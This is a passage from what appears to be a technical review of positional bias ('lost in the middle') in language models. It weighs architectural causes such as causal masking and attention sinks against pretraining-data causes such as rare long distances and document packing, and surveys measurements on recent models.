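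They also trained models of about 60 million parameters with six position encoding setups, including one with no encoding. All six developed sinks, which appeared in 20% of heads without an encoding and 18% with RoPE, so the encoding doesn't cause them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces sinks to the mask, because every later token can attend to the first one, while the first token never receives information from any other.

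Wu and colleagues present sinks as a consequence of their theorem, and some details fit. In models where each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the sink is on the first token of the whole input and not on the first token of each window. But Gu and colleagues also found that the sink has little influence on the output, because the first token's value vector is unusually short. Sinks also appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and making the first two tokens of every training sequence random moved the sink to the second token.

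A more common explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function without this constraint in a model with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%, and the prediction error rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) removed sinks from larger models by adding a gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero. But neither the mask nor softmax is necessary for the effect. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that BERT has sinks even though it has no causal mask. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found a similar pull towards the first token, growing with depth, in Mamba, a causal design without softmax attention.

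Removing attention sinks may not reduce positional bias. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) compared four models of about a million parameters and found that attention on the first token and bias in recall changed independently. Models this small are weak evidence about large ones, but the result agrees with the finding that sinks carry little content.

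### How two opposed forces produce a U

Large models do not collapse onto the first token, although the theorem predicts that very deep networks will. One reason is that the theorem leaves out residual connections. These often keep a walk back through the layers at the same token position, so recent tokens keep more of their influence.

Herasimchyk and colleagues added this to the path calculation, using the relative strength of attention and the residual connection that they measured in each layer of ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They compared each position's predicted influence with its measured influence, which is how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in the token at that position. On a scale where 0 means identical profiles and 1 means that all influence is at opposite ends, the average error over 30 combinations of model and text was 0.62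 when the calculation included only attention and 0.09 when it used the measured strengths. Most of these tests used inputs of only 256 tokens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work.

*Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) derives the U shape from two opposed forces in a simpler model. Each token is a point on a circle, and as depth increases, earlier tokens pull it towards themselves. Nearer tokens pull harder because a penalty like ALiBi's weakens the pull of distant ones. Duerinckx et al. study how strongly the last token ends up correlated with the starting value of one source token when the input tokens are random.

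Let s be the place of the source, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, let p be the total penalty over the whole input, and let c be depth times the strength of attention. Apart from a constant factor, each component of the correlation is the product of two terms:

direct(s) = p·e^(−p(1−s)) / (1 − e^(−p))

relay(s) = 1 + cY/2 + (cY)²/12 + (cY)³/144 + …, with Y = ln[(eᵖ − 1)/(e^(ps) − 1)]

The direct term is the weight that the last token gives to the source, and it rises towards the end of the input. The relay term adds the routes through other tokens. In this term, 1 represents the route with no intermediate token, cY/2 represents routes with one, (cY)²/12 represents routes with two, and so on. Y is zero at the end of the input and grows without limit towards the beginning, because an early source has more tokens after it that can pass its content on. The table gives the terms for p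 = 1 at two depths.

| Place of source | Direct | Relay, c = 0.5 | Product | Relay, c = 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 2.97 | 1.75 | 7.01 | 4.12 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.88 | 1.21 | 3.22 | 2.07 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.14 | 2.21 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| 75% | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

Both products are U-shaped. The lowest point is about a quarter of the way through the input at the smaller depth and a little past the middle at the larger depth, where the beginning is also much higher than the end. Once c exceeds 2(1 − e^(−p)), about 1.26 here, the rise at the end disappears. Duerinckx and colleagues prove that the full curve has exactly one lowest point below a similar depth limit.

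The proof covers tokens on a circle and leaves out the trained matrices that determine what a real model attends to. The U shape remained in a simulation with 48 tokens, more dimensions and random matrices close to the identity. The theory does not cover RoPE, which changes how well a query and a key match instead of multiplying the attention weight by a fixed penalty.

### Measurements layer by layer

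Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position contributes to the next-word prediction at every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. They moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time, so that every word appeared in all ten positions, and averaged each position's contribution over the words. With no bias, the last two positions would make 20% of the total contribution.

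In the early layers, the last two positions held about 30 to 40% of the importance. Their share grew with depth in all four models, and in the final layer almost all the importance was on the last token. The share of the first two positions peaked in the early layers, at more than 25% in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, then fell and levelled off. In Phi-2 it was low in every layer. The profiles were nearly identical across eight texts and a scrambled one, with correlations above 0.99. The dip in the middle was deeper in 50-word windows.

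This result differs from the path argument's prediction that depth favours the beginning, but the two concern different things. Rahimi and colleagues measured where the information used for the prediction is located at a given layer. By the last layer it has to be at the last token, because the model predicts from that token's vector alone. The path argument concerns where the information came from. The early layers are therefore the better comparison, and there the last words outweighed the first ones in these short windows. Because the text was scrambled, word order cannot be the cause, but tendencies that the models learned in pretraining could be.

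### What the mask view predicts

The mask view predicts that a network will favour the beginning even without a position encoding and before training. If the position encoding were the only cause of positional bias, a network without one should treat all positions alike. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* tested this on a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. The final vector was most sensitive to tokens at the beginning and end of the input and least sensitive to those in the middle. The sensitivity profiles with and without RoPE were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.99. RoPE favours no distance on average when queries and keys are random, as in an untrained network.

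The U in the untrained network differs somewhat from the U in accuracy curves. Its right side is a spike at the last token alone, which in a typical prompt belongs to the question rather than the last document. In the pretrained version of the model, the spike had spread over the last 10 to 15% of the tokens, so much of what could count as recency bias comes from training. The paper also doesn't claim that sensitivity measures retrieval accuracy.

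Pretraining did not fill the valley, and the ratio of the highest sensitivity to the lowest rose from about 100 to about 1,000. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* argues that the valley also slows learning, because the training signal for attending to a position shrinks by the same factor as that position's influence. If so, shuffled training would produce only weak gradients at the positions where the model needs to improve. The paper tested only ordinary pretraining, so it leaves open whether training aimed at the middle could overcome the valley.

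## The case that pretraining data teaches models to look nearby

Another explanation is that positional bias comes from the training text. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and the few dozen tokens before it are usually enough to do that. On this account, the model learns to rely on nearby text, and training on different text could change this.

### How far back the useful text lies

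In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text a prediction needs. They took passages of up to 7,000 tokens from government reports, meeting transcripts and books, and kept the cases where a model such as Llama 3 8B predicted the true next token with a clear lead over the runner-up. Then they hid all but the last 32 tokens and restored earlier tokens until the model predicted correctly again. In 75 to 80% of cases, it needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

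This method probably understates the need for distant text. It leaves out tokens that the model failed to predict, some of which may depend on an earlier passage that the model couldn't use. When Vakilian and colleagues required the model's whole probability distribution to match the one it gave with the full text, the model needed longer passages.

Distant text carries some information. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four models predict English as the preceding text gets longer. On web text, the prediction error kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, while on poetry it seemed to level off. They also tracked a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, but those from long contexts improved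 much more slowly.

The training loss helps explain this order because it usually weights every token equally. For illustration, suppose that using distant text could lower the error by 2 units on one token in a hundred, and that a better grasp of local text could lower it by 0.1 on all the others. The local improvement would lower the average error by about 0.1 and the distant one by only 0.02, so training would favour the local one. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) studies unequal token weights for this reason, and cites an earlier suggestion that ordinary training text has too few long-range dependencies.

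### How rare long distances are

A sequence of L tokens contains L − i pairs of tokens that are i places apart. Long distances are therefore rarer than short ones, even when a single document fills the whole sequence. About (1 − x)² of the pairs are at least x·L apart, so about 25% are at least half the sequence length apart and 6% are at least three quarters of it apart.

In SlimPajama, a public pretraining collection, An and colleagues report that distances of 1,024 tokens or more made up less than 20% of the total, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%. Their sequences had at most 2,048 tokens. If every sequence had been full length, the shares would have been only slightly higher, at 25% and 6%. Most of the imbalance at this length therefore arises because a sequence contains fewer distant pairs of tokens than nearby ones, and not because documents are short.

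Document length matters far more when sequences are long. Freeburg (2026) reports in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that the median document has 244 tokens in a web collection and 77,297 in a collection of books. In a 244-token document, no two tokens are more than 243 positions apart. Books have become rarer in open training collections. They made up about 15% of The Pile in 2020, 4.5% of the data for Meta's first LLaMA in 2023 and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024, and Dolma's latest version has no book source.

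Even a book supplies long distances only if the training sequences are long. Freeburg notes that most pretraining still uses sequences of 8,192 tokens, which cut *Moby-Dick* into 35 fragments. The *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a Chinese model pretrained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, and then on more than 600 billion in sequences of 32,000. About 88% of its pretraining tokens were therefore in sequences with no distance above 4,095. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found that developers use between 20 and 800 billion tokens to extend the context, typically with long documents making up 25 to 30% of the mixture.

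Some recent models train on many more long sequences. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a training stage of trillions of tokens, with sequences of up to 262,144 tokens. If a scarcity of long sequences causes the bias, such models should show less of it.

### Why rare distances get small updates

Training changes a model's parameters in proportion to the gradient, which measures how the prediction error would respond to a small change in each parameter. A pair of positions can contribute to the gradient only when it appears in a training sequence. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, express this as a bound. If p is the probability that a pair contributes to the training signal, and C is a constant that limits the size of any single contribution, then

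size of the expected update through that pair ≤ C · p

A pair that contributes in one sequence out of a thousand therefore has a ceiling one thousandth as high as that of a pair that contributes in every sequence.

A head uses the same query and key matrices at every distance, so training on nearby tokens also changes how it attends to distant ones. Mohsin and colleagues go too far in concluding that attention to distant tokens stays close to its untrained state, because their bound covers only the part of the update that passes through one pair of positions. However, the head gets little training in using those matrices after the large rotations that RoPE applies to distant pairs.

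An and colleagues tested the effect of scarcity directly. They pretrained two models of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of SlimPajama, one with sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096. Every 10 billion tokens, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and found the longest input from which the model could retrieve at least two. The model with longer sequences handled 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. Both models could handle 1,280 tokens once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. The number of times a distance occurred therefore predicted performance better than sequence length did, although two small models are too few to establish a general law.

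This result can explain recency bias but not the U-shaped curve. If rare distances were the whole problem, a model answering a question at the end of the input would be worst at using information from the beginning. An and colleagues found this in 13 open models, where most failures occurred when the numbers were in the first third of the text. But in Ma and colleagues' test of Vicuna-7B, the first document was almost as useful as the last, so something other than scarcity must improve performance at the beginning.

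### A U shape from mixed tasks

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, propose that the U shape is an adaptation to a mixture of demands. Some predictions require the whole input, as when a summary must cover every chapter, and others require only the latest part. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from random weights on tasks borrowed from research on human memory. Each model read 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns 25 times.

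In free recall, the model has to return the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In running span, it has to return only the last n items, with n drawn at random between 1 and 7. If all seven values are equally likely, the last item is needed in every trial, the fourth from the end in four trials out of seven, and the seventh from the end in one out of seven. In the combined task, the model has to give both answers.

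| Training task | GPT-2 Small and Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Near-perfect at all positions; recall starts with the first items | Same |
| Running span | Better recall near the end | Same |
| Both | U-shaped accuracy | Near-perfect; recall starts at both ends |

The combined task gives extra weight to the last seven items but not to the first ones, so the data can't explain the better recall of the beginning. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to these models processing text in order. To test this, they trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, recalled the beginning best and usually started there. T5, a transformer whose encoder has no causal mask, recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to start anywhere. These results fit the theory that causal processing favours early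 tokens, although both models also differ from GPT-2 in other ways.

They also switched off whole attention layers that had strong attention sinks. Free recall got worse, most of all for the first item, and the GPT-2 models lost their U shape on the combined task. Performance on running span hardly changed. This result is surprising because Gu and colleagues had found that sinks contribute little to a model's output. Part of the loss may come from removing whatever else those layers do, although disrupting attention at other positions did only local damage.

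Salvatore and colleagues replaced recall with sequence completion to get closer to ordinary language modelling. The models read a list of 64 random symbols, then a short run from that list, and had to continue the run. They were close to perfect when the runs came equally from all positions, or mostly from the end. When each trial included one run of each kind, accuracy was again U-shaped across list positions, though only slightly in Llama.

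These experiments show that mixed demands are enough to produce a U-shaped curve in small models. They do not show that pretraining text has such a mixture, because Salvatore and colleagues chose the proportions rather than measuring them in real text. The near-perfect results under uniform demand are encouraging for shuffling because they show that a causal model can learn to use every position. Wu and colleagues found a preference for early items after balanced training, but they tested with two conflicting answers. Balanced data may therefore raise accuracy at every position and still leave a preference that appears when sources disagree.

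### What packing does to distance

Most pretraining documents are much shorter than a training sequence, so developers join them end to end and cut the result into equal lengths. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, describes this as the standard approach. This packing creates many long distances between tokens, but tokens that far apart usually belong to unrelated documents. If documents of 244 tokens fill a sequence of 8,192, only about 3% of token pairs lie within the same document, and the model gets practice in ignoring distant text from the other 97%.

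Developers can block attention between documents that share a sequence. This keeps the model from attending to useless text, but it also removes the long distances, so a packed sequence trains a RoPE model much like a batch of short ones. Neither blocking nor allowing this attention gives the model examples in which distant text helps, whereas chunk shuffling does.

Pretrained models learn to detect where documents meet. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* tested this by joining 300-token excerpts from different articles without separators. In the pretrained Qwen2 model, influence on the output spiked at the boundaries and followed a small U-shaped profile within each excerpt. The untrained network showed no spikes. A prompt with twenty retrieved documents resembles a packed training sequence, so a learned tendency to discount text beyond a boundary might carry over to it. The paper did not test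 whether this reduces accuracy.

Changes to packing have improved long-context performance. Olmo 3 switched to best-fit packing for the stage that extends the context. This method combines documents whose lengths together fill a sequence, so it cuts fewer of them. Scores on long-context benchmarks rose substantially, though Olmo 3 also blocked attention between documents in this stage. Best-fit packing also brought steady gains for Qwen3-Coder-Next, particularly on tasks with many steps. Because the method keeps long documents whole, it adds useful distant text, and this could explain the gains as well as any reduction in misleading text.

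A long training sequence therefore doesn't guarantee practice in using distant context. Megrez2's developers built most of the data for their 32,000-token stage by joining ordinary samples. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open multilingual model, notes that few real documents span exactly the lengths of its intermediate stages. The model's developers fill part of each training step with synthetic tasks, such as questions inserted into a long document.

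### What long documents do to the middle

If scarcity causes the bias, training on long documents should reduce it without any change to the mask. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*. They used Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. They extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with 200 billion tokens of further pretraining. Documents of more than 32,000 tokens made up 75% of the data.

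Liang and colleagues inserted one sentence at different depths in a long text, asked a question about it, and measured the model's perplexity on the correct answer. At first, the model did worst when the sentence was 30 to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, where perplexity was highest. This peak in perplexity shrank substantially as training continued.

The usual pass-or-fail score was near its maximum after 20 billion tokens of extra training and was 100% beyond 50 billion, but the model kept improving, with perplexity falling until about 150 billion. After light fine-tuning, accuracy on long-document questions was 68.7% for the starting model and peaked at 79.4% for the version with 100 billion tokens of extra training.

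The run also made the model less sensitive to irrelevant text. Liang and colleagues kept 16,000 tokens between the sentence and the question and lengthened the text before the sentence. Perplexity rose with the added text in the original model but stayed low after long training. Since the distance to the sentence was fixed, the extra text, not distance alone, caused the original model's difficulty.

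Liang and colleagues also raised RoPE's base from 500,000 to 2 million for this run, which could have helped by slowing the rotation. That change can't easily explain the gains between later checkpoints, which all used the new base. But the experiment has no comparison run trained on the same amount of short text, so some of the gain could come simply from more training.

Longer training mostly strengthened abilities the model already had. Liang and colleagues looked for retrieval heads, which attend to a token in the relevant sentence while the model copies it into the answer. Of the 30 strongest heads at the start, 24 were still among the top 30 after 20 billion tokens, and at least 28 stayed there from each later checkpoint to the next. Most of these heads had thus formed during the model's earlier pretraining.

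Other developers report large gains from less data. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes training on 18 billion tokens of long documents after pretraining with sequences of 4,096 tokens. In one of the two models, retrieval of a single hidden item from 131,072 tokens rose from 19.5% to 66.9%, while the average on short tasks barely changed, from 62.7% to 62.2%. The same model still did worse on longer inputs, scoring 84% at 4,000 tokens and 60% at 128,000 on RULER, a set of thirteen long-context tasks.

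The gains continue well beyond such budgets. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained 109 combinations of model size and data budget and evaluated them on tokens that depend strongly on text outside the nearest 4,000 tokens. They fitted the error with

log(error) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^(β_s) + B_l/D_l^(β_l) + C

where N is model size, D_s and D_l are the amounts of short and long training, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Each extra long token helps less than the one before, but a model of 1.2 billion parameters was still improving after about 100 billion. The gains survived fine-tuning. Qiao and colleagues did not measure accuracy by position, so their result shows better use of distant text without showing whether the curve became flatter.

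### Changing the encoding and keeping the data

If the data alone determined the bias, models trained on the same text would develop the same bias curve regardless of their position encoding. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, RoPE and sinusoidal networks did learn the same U shape. But models without a position encoding behaved differently from RoPE models trained on the same data, both in that experiment and in Jerad and colleagues' tests.

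An and colleagues' method, STRING, renumbers positions in trained models without changing the data or the learned weights. In a nine-token example, the distances from the last token to each token in order are normally 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING first changes these to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, then adds a small offset to the first six so that the nearest tokens still count as nearest. On the test with four hidden numbers, the average score of seven models rose from 67.8% to 85.7%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 66.0% to 95.2%.

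The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn to ignore distant content because it seldom helps, since the same weights used that content well once its distance was familiar. It fits the narrower claim that models handle distances badly when those distances were rare in training. Smaller distances would also weaken any decay built into RoPE, but NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, which slow RoPE's rotation, averaged only 67.6% and 70.5%. The rarity of long distances in training therefore better explains most of this gain.

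Pretraining data explains bias toward the beginning of the input less well. Causal models favoured early items after training on balanced lists, and untrained networks already have a U-shaped sensitivity profile. The evidence from trained models is less clear. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* points out that Herasimchyk and colleagues based their architectural account on residual strengths measured in pretrained networks, which the training data may have shaped. Pretraining also deepened the dip in the middle of Qwen2's profile, but without a run on different text, it is unclear whether the data or the weak gradients in the middle caused this.

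## Whether current models still under-use distant text

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that are small, old or both. If today's large models use every part of their input equally well, shuffled training would have little to correct in them and would matter mainly for small models.

The case that models have nearly stopped under-using distant text starts from how large the problem was in 2023. *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 real Google queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer, and the rest were the passages without it that a search system ranked most relevant. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the answer passage moved to the middle. The model scored 88.3% with only the answer passage and 56.1% with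 no passages, and in its worst positions among 20 or 30 passages it scored below 56.1%. It was also least accurate in the middle when it only had to copy out a random code stored under a given key. A version of the model with a context window four times as long had almost the same accuracy at each position.

### Twenty documents in 2026

Li and colleagues ran a similar twenty-document test on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They used 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the difference in points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, with thinking switched off.

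| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
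| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The drop was more than 20 points in 2023 and is now 2 or 3 points in English. But the effect of model size is less regular than Li and colleagues' summary suggests. The average difference halves between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and then hardly changes. DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but the same average difference, and its difference in Arabic is more than twice as large.

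Chance accounts for part of the remaining gap. With 500 questions, a gap of 2.1 points is hard to tell from zero, but the smallest model's gap of 8.0 points is probably real. Most of the curves are also still U-shaped, a pattern that random noise would not produce so regularly.

Part of the improvement could also come from an easier test. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same collection of questions and documents, so most have nothing to do with the question. In the 2023 test, Liu and colleagues used the passages most likely to confuse a model.

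Large models may also know many of the answers already. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a measure that allows for this:

share of benefit recovered = (score with full input − score with no evidence) / (score with evidence alone − score with no evidence)

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 32.2 points higher when given only the answer document than when answering from memory, but with the document in the worst positions of a longer input, it scored lower than from memory. Suppose a stronger model answers 80% of the questions from memory and 90% with the answer document alone. A two-point difference between positions would then be a fifth of the ten points the documents can add. Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. On synthetic tasks, they recovered less of the benefit when the evidence was inside a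 long input than when they received it by itself.

A more careful test on small models still shows a clear bias. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) used Liu and colleagues' questions with ten documents, moving the answer document through all ten positions while keeping the nine distractors fixed. On 800 questions, the open transformer Pythia-2.8B was 5.2 points more accurate with the answer at the beginning (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.2) and 7.5 points more accurate with it at the end than with it in the middle. In three other open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Nemotron-H 8B, the beginning had an advantage of 4.1 to 7.6 points. The same procedure with a sham answer document gave an advantage close to zero, so the method itself does not create the advantage.

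In a run of 200 questions, they found that changing the prompt template cut the transformer's advantage at the beginning from 7.0 points to 0.5. That 6.5-point change is larger than the difference in English between the smallest model in Li and colleagues' table and GPT-5.2, so figures from studies with different prompts are not directly comparable.

### What thinking changes

Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 had flatter curves with thinking switched on. Among 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without, the standard mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% and had not cited the most relevant document in 28%. The cause was unclear in the rest. The first two are errors of comparison and selection, which a model can correct if it writes out several candidate passages before it chooses. Writing them out also puts the relevant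 facts close to where the model produces its answer. That would help regardless of what caused the bias, although Li and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* because they ran Qwen3-8B in both modes. With thinking on, the model did at least as well with 16 distractors as with only the two documents it needed. Without thinking, the standard models they tested did much worse with distractors. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 40.5% to an average of 23.3%. Thinking mode wrote about six times as many tokens on one of the two datasets. Li and colleagues also name the extra computation and delay as the main drawback of thinking.

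Asking older models to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* with GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B, an open model that uses ALiBi. Accuracy rose in most settings when the prompt included worked examples, but the differences between positions remained. The gain from thinking in recent models therefore probably comes from how they learned to reason, not simply from a longer answer.

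The order of the input can still bias recent thinking models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers, and presented each pair in both orders. It measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. It predicted a bias below 0.05 for three thinking models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, but of the three only Gemini 3.1 Pro met that, at 0.038. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias of the models tested, at 0.002, and Qwen3 8B had the largest, at 0.192. Li and colleagues found a similar bias in Chinese multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on which of the four letters marked the correct option, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. These inputs are short, so distance can't explain the bias, and a model that favours one place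 in a short list may still use distant text well.

### Inputs of 100,000 tokens and more

Twenty passages of 100 tokens total about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages. Current models accept inputs hundreds of times longer, and a flat curve over a few pages doesn't guarantee a flat one over a book.

The shape of the bias changes with input length. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs, placed a fact at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models mostly did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. A few, such as Llama 3, still favoured the beginning. These results fit An and colleagues' finding that most failures in long inputs involve the first third of the text, and suggest that the U shape appears mainly in short inputs.

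Newer models are much better at simple retrieval from inputs this long. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, placed two facts independently at random among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts and asked a question that required both. The inputs ranged from 10,000 to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters. The two facts could be a book's length apart, so distance alone does not stop these models from combining information.

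The needed facts were easy to spot, however, since no other sentence resembled them. Banerjee and colleagues' harder test hides a sentence in a book, such as one saying that a character is vegan, and asks a question that depends on it, such as which character can't eat a certain fish dish. The question and the sentence share no key words, so the model has to infer the connection. Between 300,000 and 900,000 characters, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points when the prompt asked them to cite the lines that supported their answer. The figures are rough because each length had only sixteen combinations of sentence and place. But an instruction to cite adds no information about the story, so these models were able to use the distant sentence and did not always do so by default.

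In another version, the key sentence was exactly in the middle of the book, and a second sentence elsewhere stated the fact linking it to the question. Gemini 3 Flash cited the middle sentence in 99.5% of cases and the second in 99.8%. GPT-5 cited them in 95.1% and 98.6% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 64.6% and 21.4%. The rates for the middle sentence are better evidence of whether models neglect distant text. The second sentence agreed with common knowledge, for instance that a dish contains fish, so a model could answer without using or citing it. The strongest of these models almost always found a sentence in the middle of a long book, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the same period, missed it about a third of the time.

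### When the evidence lies in several places

Finding one passage is easier for models than using several that are spread apart. In 2024, Tian and colleagues tested nine models on inputs of 32,000 tokens using LongPiBench, their benchmark with ten relevant pieces. When all ten pieces sat together, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 still had a severe lost-in-the-middle problem, but the 14-billion version, with the same architecture and training methods, mostly did not. When the pieces were moved apart, scores fell in all four sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters, and extra size helped only a little. Commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini also got worse. On code completion, where a model had to find the right functions in a long manual, scores varied by 20 to 30% as the spacing changed. On the two retrieval tasks, scores fell steeply as the spacing first increased, then more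 slowly.

The benchmark's 7,040 inputs come from only 55 questions across three tasks, with each question tested at 4 lengths and in 32 arrangements. Each point on a curve therefore averages fewer than twenty questions. The overall trend is credible because it repeats across models, but the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

Baker and colleagues found the same pattern with questions that need two to four documents out of twenty. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B did better when the needed documents were next to each other than when distractors separated them. The study tested at most nine arrangements per question, out of a possible 190 for two documents and 4,845 for four. Shortening the documents to summaries or lists of facts made accuracy vary less with the documents' positions, but it also left out information, and both models' overall accuracy fell.

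Comparing adjacent documents with separated ones doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because models do best with documents at the beginning or end of the input. Two adjacent documents can both be at the beginning or both at the end, but when documents are far apart, at least one is often in the middle. Models could do worse on separated documents for that reason alone.

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish the two explanations. They gave models a list of 18 documents, two of which were needed to answer the question, and divided the list into thirds of six documents each. In one series, both needed documents were in the same third, and the distance between them grew from one place to five. In the other, they were in different thirds. The experiment tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 questions from MuSiQue, a set of Wikipedia questions that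 require chaining two facts, and on 402 questions about invented news events.

On MuSiQue, varying the distance between the two documents within the same third of the context typically changed accuracy by no more than about 3 points, and by 1.87 on average. Moving both documents to a different third changed it by 8.31 points on average. The largest change was in Ministral 8B, which lost 14.75 points when both documents moved from the first third to the last.

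Zhang and colleagues report that when the two documents are in different thirds, accuracy falls to the level of the worse position, which they call the "weakest link effect". The table compares this claim with their MuSiQue results for two models. The third column is the average of two scores, one with both documents in the first of those thirds and one with both in the other.

| Model and places of the two documents | Accuracy (%) | Average of the two thirds | Worse third |
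|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, first and middle | 30.1 | 31.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, first and last | 29.1 | 31.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, middle and last | 27.7 | 27.9 | 27.6 |
| Ministral 8B, first and middle | 21.5 | 24.2 | 18.7 |

The accuracies lie between the average and the worse third, so the name somewhat overstates the effect, because a good position for one document partly makes up for a bad position for the other. The third row is the best evidence against an effect of distance. This model does almost equally well with documents in the middle and last thirds, so the row mostly isolates distance, and placing the documents six positions apart lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points compared with keeping them in the same third.

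In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that gave the numbers of the two needed documents. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both documents were in the last third, which closed most of the gap to the first third. This indicates that the models fail at finding the documents, since they could combine the two facts once told where to look. They note that the hint also spares the model from considering the other sixteen documents, so the gain is an upper limit on what better searching alone could achieve.

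The kind of distractor mattered here too. On the questions about invented events, the models showed little bias when the distractors came from the same story. With documents from unrelated stories, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.3% in the first third and 58.5% in the last. Li and colleagues' random distractors might lead one to expect the reverse, since they should make a test easier. So neither kind of distractor reliably hides or reveals the bias.

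The main pattern also held in tests on a third dataset, on questions that need three or four documents, and on a model with 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues did not test models above 70 billion parameters or any other number of documents.

### Newer models on real documents

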